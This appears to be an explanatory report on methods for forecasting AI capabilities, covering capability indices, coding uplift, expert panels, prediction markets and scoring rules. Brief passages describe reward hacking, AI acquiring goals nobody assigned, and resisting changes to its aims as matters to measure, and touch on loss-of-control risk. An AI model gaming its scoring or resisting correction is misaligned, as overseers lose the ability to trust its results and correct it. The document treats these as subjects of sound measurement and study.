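Because single benchmarks saturate, the ECI joins many of them into one longer scale. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores through

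expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1 (invented values). A model at 150 on the index should score 50%, one at 161 should score 75%, and one at 176 should score 93%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. Adding a harder benchmark extends the same scale upwards.

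The index's units are a convention, like IQ points. A rise from 130 to 145 is not necessarily the same amount of improvement as a rise from 145 to 160, so a straight line on the index may partly reflect how the scale was built. The index also measures only what its benchmarks test, so if none of them tests whether an agent can keep to its objective for a week, a higher score is just indirect evidence that it can.

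The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the index, and that better software adds further points at a steady rate. The model can then convert between effective compute and the index, but the straight line it extends is itself an assumption.

Anthropic keeps a similar index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, taking other evidence into account, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains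 most of the acceleration.

If so, AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and trends should bend upwards. Outsiders can't check this properly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters also have to avoid counting the acceleration twice. If AI is already speeding up research, today's growth rate includes that help. A model that treats today's rate as what humans would achieve alone, then adds a boost for AI, will give dates that are too early. The AI Futures Project found and corrected this mistake in its own code.

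### Predicting a score in two steps

An index can also help predict scores on a particular test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. The preferred method first predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. The rating comes from a site where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The second step uses an S-shaped curve because scores can't exceed 100%. Using the rating helps because many models have one, while few have been through an expensive agent test, so the first step can use a lot of data even when the second can't.

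They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and that agents with a simple setup would solve 54%. The best published scores were about 81%, six points below the forecast, while simple agents with little more than a command line solved over 70%, more than 15 points above it. Models had come to need much less help from the software around them. A forecaster who applies the method to persistence should expect similar errors, since a reminder system that helps one generation of models a lot may add little to the next.

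### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to uplift when it forecasts the Automated Coder, its milestone for replacing human programmers. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but using it makes the forecast less dependent on whether the time-horizon trend changes.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. In the simplest version of their method,

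waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part of the uplift above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

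| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift is a guess, but it has little effect on the forecast. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value implied by the project's full model, delays the forecast date by only four months. The doubling time matters much more, and little evidence supports the estimate of it.

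A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In a survey from April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4, but Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees overestimate how much their own company's product helps them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement between these estimates.

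The doubling time comes mainly from the staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above the long-term trend on Anthropic's index. The AI Futures Project therefore dated the result to when a model that good would have arrived on trend, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who feel progress has been slower.

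A constant bias in the surveys does not affect the estimated doubling time. If employees always report three times the true gain, the factor of three cancels. It does not cancel if enthusiasm grew between the surveys or if the surveys reached different people. The surveys did reach different people. The 1.25 was the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, whereas the 4 was a geometric mean from a different survey. Small errors in the early figure also have large effects. If the true uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the raw doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two.

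A randomised experiment avoids relying on what people believe about their own speed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is the speed-up from one model to another, so it can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's figure of 2, which is the speed-up over working without AI. The experiment was also a pilot with one task. Repeating it with each new model would give forecasters a much better estimate of the doubling time than staff surveys can.

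A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised a more basic objection, that speeding up programmers is different from replacing them. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the other 5%, uplift would be 20, but a company that fired its programmers would produce nothing. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much work is left to automate. That is reasonable as long as the last few per cent of the work resemble the rest. If they consist of deciding what to build or noticing that a project has gone wrong, uplift could stop rising just short of the milestone, or pass 20 while people are still needed.

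The full AI Futures Model relaxes several assumptions of the simple version. It lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more coding tasks, and it tracks changes in computing power, in the number of human researchers and in how much AI speeds up research. The three authors then combine the uplift, time-horizon and revenue versions with their own weights and adjust the result by judgement. In August 2026 their forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

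| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation or voluntary pauses has reason to expect later dates. The early dates nearly agree, but the late ones are 40 years apart. Lifland moves his forecast later because the model may contain unknown mistakes and developers may run short of good training data. He has some reason for caution, since he now thinks his earlier median of 2030 for a similar milestone was better than the December 2028 given by the group's earlier model. Halstead lowered the chance of arrival by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. He also suggests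 that poor judgement and misaligned behaviour, more than limited technical skill, could become what keeps AI from taking over.

### Tests and ordinary work

These trends come mostly from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which may be why models improve on them so fast. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

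METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tries to cover more of this ground by testing abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models named in the title have the highest scores on the ECI, but neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

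*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies with horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as test results, doubling every four months, it would lag them by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and the comparison uses inferred horizons, not ones that METR measured. Still, forecasters whose question concerns ordinary work should start from data of this kind where they can get it, even if the benchmark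 offers a longer and smoother trend.

### From software tasks to persistent goals

Long tasks require some persistence. METR's typical example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent that forgot its objective halfway through would fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Being reliable and adapting to mistakes are close to what staying on task means. A rising horizon is therefore fair evidence that agents are getting better at keeping an objective they have been given, though it doesn't separate persistence from skill.

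Task lengths are measured in hours of human labour, so they must be converted to clock time to be compared with the week-on-task criterion (seven days by the clock, in 80% of runs). Assuming an agent works five times as fast as a person, it would spend less than two and a half hours on a 12-hour task, and a week of continuous work would correspond to 840 hours of human labour. Going from 12 to 840 hours takes 6.1 doublings, and requiring 80% reliability adds about 2.3 more. At four months per doubling, agents would meet the criterion in December 2028. They would meet it in early 2028 at 89 days per doubling, and in early 2031 at seven months.

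These dates could be too early or too late. They could be too late because the agent only has to be still working on its objective, which should be easier than succeeding at it. An agent that mostly waits for replies also does less work in a week than the calculation assumes, which again makes the criterion easier to meet. But the test includes planned distractions, which METR's self-contained tasks lack, so the dates could also be too early. The estimate is best used as a starting point, to be corrected once somebody runs the actual test.

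Software around the model can also supply persistence that the model lacks. METR runs every model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. A scaffold could restate the objective every hour or make the agent reread its plan before each action. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per hour of losing its objective and never recovers it unaided. After 100 hours, only 37% of its runs are still pursuing the objective. If an hourly reminder always restores the objective, about 99% of runs are pursuing it at any moment, even though the model is the same. A forecaster can measure the scaffold's contribution by running the agent with and without the reminders.

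Whether the persistence comes from the scaffold or the model makes a large difference to safety, but none to predictions of what the whole system can do. A company can deploy the two together, and the combination will pursue its aim for as long as the reminders keep coming. People can read, change or delete an objective stored in a file, provided the agent can't write to the file itself. They can't do the same with an aim that training has built into the model's parameters. People also can't tell from a trend in the combination's scores whether the model's need for reminders is shrinking.

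METR's trend does not measure whether models have goals that nobody assigned. Every task in its suite states an objective, and the score records whether the agent achieved it. A model with a lasting aim of its own would get the same score as a model without one if both did the work. The closest evidence comes from reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing result by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and so pursues something other than what the tester wanted. METR screens for these runs and rescores them before fitting its curve, so the trend does not show the behaviour separately. Forecasting unassigned goals would require a separate measure, taken the same way for each successive model, such as how often the model acts to preserve an aim when no one has asked it to.

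## Asking experts and combining the evidence

No trend line shows when AI systems might acquire aims that nobody gave them, and forecasters need judgement even to relate existing trends to persistent goals. They can rely on their own judgement or ask many people and combine the answers. The combined forecast depends on whom they ask, how they word the question, and whether respondents gain anything by being right.

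### Researcher surveys and the LEAP panel

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences, and thousands of them answered the 2023 survey. They know the technology but aren't necessarily good forecasters, and their payment doesn't depend on accuracy. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that respondents to an early round had less experience and fewer citations than non-respondents, and that both traits were associated with more optimistic views about timing.

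Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to reduce such problems. 339 experts took part in its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also recruited about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence.

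Panellists answer five or six questions about once a month. Each question comes with background data and a written resolution criterion. When the answer is a quantity, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. In the early surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Accuracy prizes provide little incentive on a question about 2040, so the institute mixes near-term and long-term questions. It plans to check whether the people who do best on the near-term questions hold different views about the long-term ones.

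The sample still doesn't match the group the institute wanted to represent. Staff of the leading AI developers made up 18% of that group but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of the group but 28% of respondents. Correcting for these differences hardly changed the results. But the correction gives extra weight to the lab employees who replied, so it would miss the views of those who expect the fastest progress if they were too busy to reply.

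A panel's median also hides a lot of disagreement. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts expected 9% or less and another quarter 30% or more. Across all questions of this type, about half of the total spread came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and half from disagreement between them.

### Prediction platforms

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that probabilities on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but that forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

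Market prices are harder to interpret when the event is far away. If a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1 in ten years, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, they should pay only 0.5 / 1.05¹⁰, or about 31 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by 19 percentage points. Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its forecasters earn points instead of staking money, but points that arrive in ten years are a weak reward.

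Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that the platforms cover few questions and that people exploit the wording of resolution criteria. He reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, which would let a forecaster get an answer about her own criterion within minutes. How well they handle conditional questions is still unclear. An AI system that forecasts AI progress has probably read the published forecasts, so she shouldn't count its answer as independent of them.

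### How wording changes the answer

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming humans at every task, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The forecasts are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier since the previous year's survey, and the date for outperforming humans 13 years earlier. Even with one definition, framing the question differently can shift the date by 10 to 15 years.

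Experts' forecasts can depend on whether a survey asks for a date or for a probability by a date. "In what year will the chance reach 50%?" and "What is the chance within 20 years?" should give consistent answers, but AI Impacts' respondents have tended to imply later arrival when asked for a probability. Suppose half of a sample gives 2040 as the 50% date, which implies a chance of at least 50% by 2046, while the other half puts the chance by 2046 at 40%. Nobody knows which wording better captures what people believe, so a survey should use both and report the difference between the results.

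The format in which people give a probability matters most for unlikely events. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

Summaries can also omit respondents' comments on the question. In LEAP's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, because the human baseline dates from 2024 and many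 AI systems get repeated attempts to beat it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in this argument, but the institute's full report recorded the same doubts.

### The question about the panel's own vote

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute's November 2025 white paper reported these figures as probabilities, which made it seem that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

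Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate can be almost certain to win an election with 55% of the vote. Building on this argument, the blogger titotal found three different questions in the white paper: the survey asked about the share of votes, a footnote described the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice, and the main text gave the chance of rapid progress itself.

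The same beliefs produce different answers to each. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks "rapid" would win the panel's vote 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it weren't. She also expects it to receive 85% of the votes in a rapid world and 20% otherwise. (The first three figures are titotal's, and the vote shares simplify his example.)

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
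|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Her belief | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to win the vote? | 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 | 36% |
| What share of votes will "rapid" get? | 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 | 35% |

Even the 35% depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalised the square of the error, so her best answer was the average share. If it had penalised the size of the error, her best answer would have been the median, 20%. Few people would work this out during a survey whose scenarios ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question.

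By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, while votes can simply be counted. They also argued that the error hardly affected the report's five main findings. Both points are fair, but rewording the report can't show which question each respondent was answering. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a question about the vote, which the institute can score.

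Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and respondents had no option for less progress. The institute replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too. If so, a vote for "slow" could mean that the respondent expects either steady progress or almost none.

### What the panel expected in 2026

LEAP asked about AI research in its fourth survey, in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

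The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered METR's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

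The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If it doubled every seven months, the slowest of METR's published growth rates, it would pass eight hours in 17 months, around September 2027. Experts therefore either expected a sharp slowdown or gave the trend little weight. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median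 in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the medians may come from different experts. The question is again about the panel's opinion, but this time it asks for a probability.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they have changed their minds. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in about nine months, and experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In a survey that draws a new sample each time, a similar shift could occur because different people replied.

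### What company leaders say

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. According to a summary by Murphy and colleagues, they predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and internal results months before anyone else. They also need to attract investors and staff, and predicting an early date helps with both. How much a statement should change a forecast therefore depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it even if it were false. Suppose a forecaster gives a capacity a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and then a company leader says that it will. If the leader would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it wasn't,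 the forecast should rise only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence. If the leader instead said that the capacity was at least five years away, and would say so 5% of the time if it were coming within two years and 30% of the time if it weren't, the forecast should fall to 4%.

If inside knowledge explained the early dates, people in the AI industry should give earlier dates than academics. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's groups, and these were rarely statistically significant. But only 20 of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and an ordinary employee may not know what the chief executive knows. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged the leaders only slightly too optimistic over the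 previous 18 months, so dismissing them would also be a mistake.

The estimates that companies must prepare under the EU's code of practice may be biased toward late dates instead, because an early date would require a company to pay for stronger safeguards sooner. If a chief executive gives investors an estimate of two years but the company's safety framework uses five, a regulator should ask the company to explain the difference.

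### Combining the methods

Suppose a forecaster has three forecasts for the week-on-task criterion (seven days, in 80% of runs), each from a different method. She gives each method a weight and, for each date, takes the weighted average of the probabilities. The result is called a mixture. The figures are invented.

| Forecast | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
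|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon trend | 0.5 | 15% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Expert panel | 0.3 | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Sales of long unattended jobs | 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Mixture | | 11% | 44% | 69% | 86% |
| After adjustment | | 10% | 39% | 63% | 80% |

For 2029, the mixture gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 44%. Its median is around September 2030. Averaging the three median dates instead would put the date about eight months later and would not show the 11% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

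The last row adjusts for the fact that none of the three methods involved watching an agent deal with planned distractions for a week. The forecaster gives a 20% chance that this omission makes all three misleading, in which case she would put the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at only 20%. Her final estimate for that date is 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 20%, or 39%.

Before combining forecasts, a forecaster has to make sure they rest on the same assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while LEAP's panellists generally forecast what will actually happen. If she sees a 10% chance that regulation will delay arrival until after 2029, she should lower a 60% forecast of arrival by the end of 2029 to 54% if it assumes the fastest feasible development. She should leave the panel's figure unchanged, since its members have presumably already allowed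 for regulation.

Weighting forecasts well can matter more than having many of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus tournament in which a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots trailed professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Methods of forecasting AI capacities have no similar track record, so forecasters have to rely on argument to weight them. Lifland and colleagues favour coding uplift over the time horizon partly because they expect uplift to follow a simpler curve as effective compute grows. They concede that the time horizon is easier to measure, and that it measures coding ability more directly than revenue does.

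Each of the three then adjusts the combined forecast for the Automated Coder. Lifland makes a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes than with the group's previous model, because they have tested this one more thoroughly. Halstead sees two reasons to expect an earlier date. Early results suggest that Claude Opus 5 is about as good as human experts at judging which research to pursue, and he has come to expect more spending on data centres since December 2025, when the forecasting model's inputs were set. But he gives more weight to unknown problems that could delay arrival, so he lowers the chance of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, and also lowers the chance for 2030.

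Kokotajlo adjusts the model's date the least, moving it one month earlier because comparing real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario gives a date in mid-2027.

### When agreement counts for less

Agreement between methods justifies more confidence when they use separate evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, and each of two methods alone would move her to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is entirely separate, she can multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If they use the same evidence, she should stay at 80%. A mixture of the two forecasts gives 80% in both cases, which is too cautious when the evidence is separate. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues warn that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts may not itself be well calibrated.

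The AI Futures Project's three methods, whose similar dates reassured Kokotajlo, can share an error because they all rely on one model of compute and software progress. Suppose each method gives a wait of two years, assuming that effective compute grows 8.1-fold a year. If it actually grows only fourfold a year, the wait would be 2 × ln 8.1 / ln 4, or about three years, and all three methods would have agreed on a date about a year too early.

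A forecaster can look for such dependence by changing one input at a time and counting how many results change. Dependence is harder to detect when it comes from one person choosing the inputs for every method, because someone who expects AI to acquire a capacity in 2028 may find inputs that lead to 2028 more plausible. It would help to have a different person choose the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results.

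### Questions about loss of control

Panels have answered questions about the harm AI might do, but few about the capacities that would lead to it. For example, AI Impacts has asked researchers how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their answers don't estimate when AI might acquire any of the capacities that would lead to that outcome.

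*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so these are not forecasts of AI pursuing its own aims. Experts also gave a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. These estimates also combine misuse, accidents and loss of control.

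LEAP has come closest to asking about capacities of this kind in its *Wave 2* (2025). Panellists predicted what share of the expert panel would agree by the end of 2030 that each item on a list was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. Like the question about scenarios, this one asks for a share of votes, so the answers aren't probabilities that a limitation will remain.

The highlights of LEAP's surveys on AI research, timelines and risks include no question about when an AI system will first pursue an objective for a week, return to an old aim in a new session without being prompted, or regularly resist changes to its aims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth survey, which was about benefits.

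A panel could answer the week-on-task question now. The organisers would provide the full resolution criterion, including the number of runs and the distractions, and say whether to assume that governments do not intervene in AI development. Half the panel would give the probability of a pass by the end of 2028, and the other half the year in which the chance reaches 50%. The organisers could also ask for conditional forecasts, as METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did in a pilot in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the acceleration of AI research, and its effects on society, under several hypothetical conditions. For example, panellists could say how their answer would change if an agent passed a three-day version of the test by mid-2027. Once that result was known, forecasters could update without surveying the panel again.

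## Testing a forecast

People can't know in 2026 whether a forecast for 2030 is right, but they have to decide now how far to rely on it. They can check whether any outcome would prove it wrong, score any parts whose dates have passed, compare early developments with what the forecaster expected, and test the method on past data.

### Whether it can fail

The forecast "AI will soon develop goals of its own" can't be proved wrong, because it has no deadline and no criterion for what counts as a goal of its own. A testable forecast has a deadline, a written resolution criterion such as the week-on-task rule, and somebody to apply it. That judge should not gain from the answer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. For the same reason, a developer that must pay for stronger safeguards once its model passes a test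 shouldn't decide whether the model passed.

Somebody also has to run the test. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that some agent could pass by the end of 2028 and, if one could, a 50% chance that anyone will have published the necessary runs by then. She should then forecast a 30% chance of a published pass by that date. If 2028 ends without a test, the question resolves as "no", but we learn almost nothing about the agents. It is better to agree beforehand to cancel the question in that case.

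Some forecasters avoid being proved wrong by repeatedly postponing the predicted date. Someone who says in 2026 that a capacity is two years away, and says so again in 2027 and 2028, never reaches the latest deadline. Readers can still test these forecasts by keeping each dated version and scoring it when it comes due.

### Scoring rules

A forecast of 30% isn't wrong because the event happened. A scoring rule instead measures how far the stated probability was from the outcome. The Brier score for one question is

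(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

To score a forecast of a date, we can treat it as several questions. Suppose forecasters A and B give these probabilities that a capacity will have arrived:

| | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 90% |
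| Outcome if it arrives in 2027 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Their summed squared errors are

A: 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.75

B: 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.

B does much better. Answering 50% to all three questions would also have scored 0.75, so A's forecast was no more accurate than an uninformed guess. But if the capacity had not arrived by the end of 2028, A would have done better, scoring 0.35 to B's 1.46.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability given to what happened, and again a lower number is better. A gave 20% to arrival during 2027 (30% minus 10%) and scores 1.61. B gave 30% and scores 1.20. The score depends only on the probability given to the year of arrival, so B gets no credit for having put another 40% on the year before. But the difference between two scores shows how far to shift trust between the forecasters. A reader who trusted A and B equally beforehand should now favour B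 by 30 to 20, which means a 60% chance that B's probabilities were the better ones, so a single arrival date is weak evidence about who forecasts well.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event that was judged unlikely happens. If one forecaster gave the event a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. People who must prepare for early arrival depend on these small probabilities, so they have reason to look at the logarithmic score too.

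Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. If someone believes the chance is p and states q, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. This isn't true of every reasonable-looking rule. If we penalised the plain distance between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 0%. She would do best to hide her doubt.

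### Calibration and why it takes many questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance actually happen, and likewise for other probabilities. With ten such events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will still see five or fewer happen 15% of the time. With a hundred, she can expect between about 61 and 79 to happen.

These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, and questions about AI progress rarely are. A's three probabilities all concern a single date, so once we know the year of arrival we know all three answers. Different benchmarks also tend to move together, because the same new models take all of them. If the outcomes of n questions have an average correlation of r, they carry roughly as much information about a forecaster's average error as

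n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Todd, who found that most AI forecasters of the previous 18 months had erred in the same direction, was therefore looking at something closer to one large surprise than to dozens of separate mistakes.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If half of all events on a list happen, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Her average Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, is just as well calibrated and scores 0.09.

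### Evidence from intermediate steps

Until a forecast's date arrives, the best evidence about it comes from intermediate developments. Sarma and colleagues suggest naming in advance the developments that should trigger a revision. For example, anyone who assumed a long wait should revise that assumption if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or largely automate more than half of AI research.

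The more the competing forecasts disagreed about a step, the more it should count. Suppose an early forecast gave a 70% chance that an agent would pass a three-day persistence test by mid-2027, and a late forecast gave 20%. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the early forecast by 3.5. A failure multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.4. If both had given 70%, the result would not change the odds, however impressive it was.

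New evidence can conflict with a forecasting model long before the model's final date. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure and used these to revise their dates.

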